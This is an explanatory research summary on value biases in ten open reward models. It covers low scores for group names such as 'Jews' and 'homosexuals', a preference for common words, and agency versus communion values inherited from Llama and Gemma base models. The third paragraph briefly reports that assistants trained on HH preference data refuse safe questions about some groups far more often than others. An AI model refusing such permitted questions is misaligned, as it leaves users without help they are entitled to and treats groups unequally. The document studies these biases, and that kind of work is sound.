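The study ranked every possible one-token answer, without sampling, for each of ten open reward models. The models have 2 to 27 billion parameters, and all place high on RewardBench. Two are small models from Ray2333's GRM series.

The 2-billion-parameter GRM, built on Gemma, gave its highest scores to forms of "love", "wonder" and "hope". Words for murder and rape, slurs, and "blacks" scored near the bottom. The 3-billion-parameter GRM, built on Llama, scored "freedom" highest and gave most of its lowest scores to fragments of computer code. But "homosexuals" had the second-lowest score, above only one of those fragments.

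Any group of people is an odd answer to this question, so a low score alone proves little. But when the researchers searched for the lowest-scoring short answers from the Gemma model, "Jews" appeared for both the greatest thing ever and the worst thing ever. If the word scored low only because it suited one question badly, it should have scored higher on the opposite question, so that explanation is less likely.

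They also compared the models' rankings with those from a website where 12,515 users had made 1.8 million choices, each between two things with Wikipedia pages. Among about 7,500 items, users ranked "Black people" around 200th, and the models ranked it around 6,600th on average. The users are not a representative sample. The models' rankings also differed from one another, with five ranking "unconditional love" first and one ranking "sports bra" first.

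Christian and colleagues suspect that harmlessness training causes the low scores, because group names often appear in the rejected or unsafe responses of preference data. The HH data have the same imbalance in their prompts, and assistants trained on them refuse safe questions about some groups far more often than others. This remains a hypothesis because the developers of the ten models documented their training data poorly. The problem isn't limited to small models. By analogy with the prefix experiment, the obvious remedy would be to add pairs in which a group's name appears equally often in chosen and rejected responses, but Christian and colleagues did not test a remedy.

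Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. On the question about the worst thing ever, this held for eight of the ten models even after allowing for how positive or negative each word is. A word should not score higher just for being common, so this preference probably comes from the starting model, whose original training rewarded predicting common words.

### Values from the starting model

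The difference between "love" and "freedom" also comes from the starting model. The two GRMs had the same developer and similar preference data, but one started from Gemma and the other from Llama. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, by much the same group of researchers, tested whether this was a pattern. The researchers gave the ten reward models 54 versions of the question. They used a list of words that psychologists had sorted into agency (individual achievement, as in "success" and "freedom") and communion (relationships, as in "love" and "family").

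Llama models consistently ranked agency words higher than Gemma models did, and Gemma models ranked communion words higher. Of the ten highest-scoring tokens, Gemma models had an average of five communion words and no agency words, while Llama models had an average of 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words. The difference is one of degree, since Llama models also gave high scores to communion words such as "love".

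To rule out differences in training, the researchers trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical data and settings. The gap between the two in how much they favoured communion was widest at the start and narrowed only during the first third of training. In separate runs with 13,000 to 106,000 preference pairs, more data left a smaller gap, and it took about 100,000 pairs to largely remove it. The choice between two preference datasets made little difference. Reward models built on Qwen favoured communion even more than those built on Gemma, and they still differed from both other families after 100,000 pairs.

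Ray2333's GRMs still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 preference pairs. Keeping the original language head during training, as GRMs do, may help preserve the starting model's values, but nobody has tested this explanation directly.

The same preferences are visible before any reward training. If a starting model gives a token probability p and another gives it probability q, log(q/p) acts like a reward for moving from the first model to the second. The trouble is that this ratio can be huge for junk tokens that neither model would ever write. The researchers therefore weighted it by the average probability:

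score = ½(p + q) × log(q/p).

A token whose probability rises from one in ten million to one in a hundred thousand has a log ratio of 4.6 but a score of 0.00002, while one that rises from 20% to 60% has a log ratio of 1.1 and a score of 0.44. In the comparison from Gemma 2 2B to Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" had the highest score of more than 85,000 shared tokens, and "Love" had the second lowest, just above a formatting mark.

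"Freedom" beat "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama model (1 to 70 billion parameters) with a Gemma model (2 to 27 billion). The gap generally grew with size, so a larger reward model from the same family would not fix it. More preference data helps for some families. Where it doesn't, a developer who cares about the difference has to consider it when choosing the starting model.

It is unclear how much this matters in practice, because the scores are for one-word answers. Assistants rarely give such answers, and most questions about values don't have them. A word's score on its own may be a poor guide to its effect in the middle of a paragraph, and models that split words into tokens differently are hard to compare. In the earlier study, an automated search for longer answers that the Gemma-based GRM scores highly found similar themes, but the results were strings like "authentic Love" surrounded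 by broken grammar. A more direct test would be to train two copies of an assistant, one against each reward model, and compare their advice on a question such as whether to move away from family for a job.
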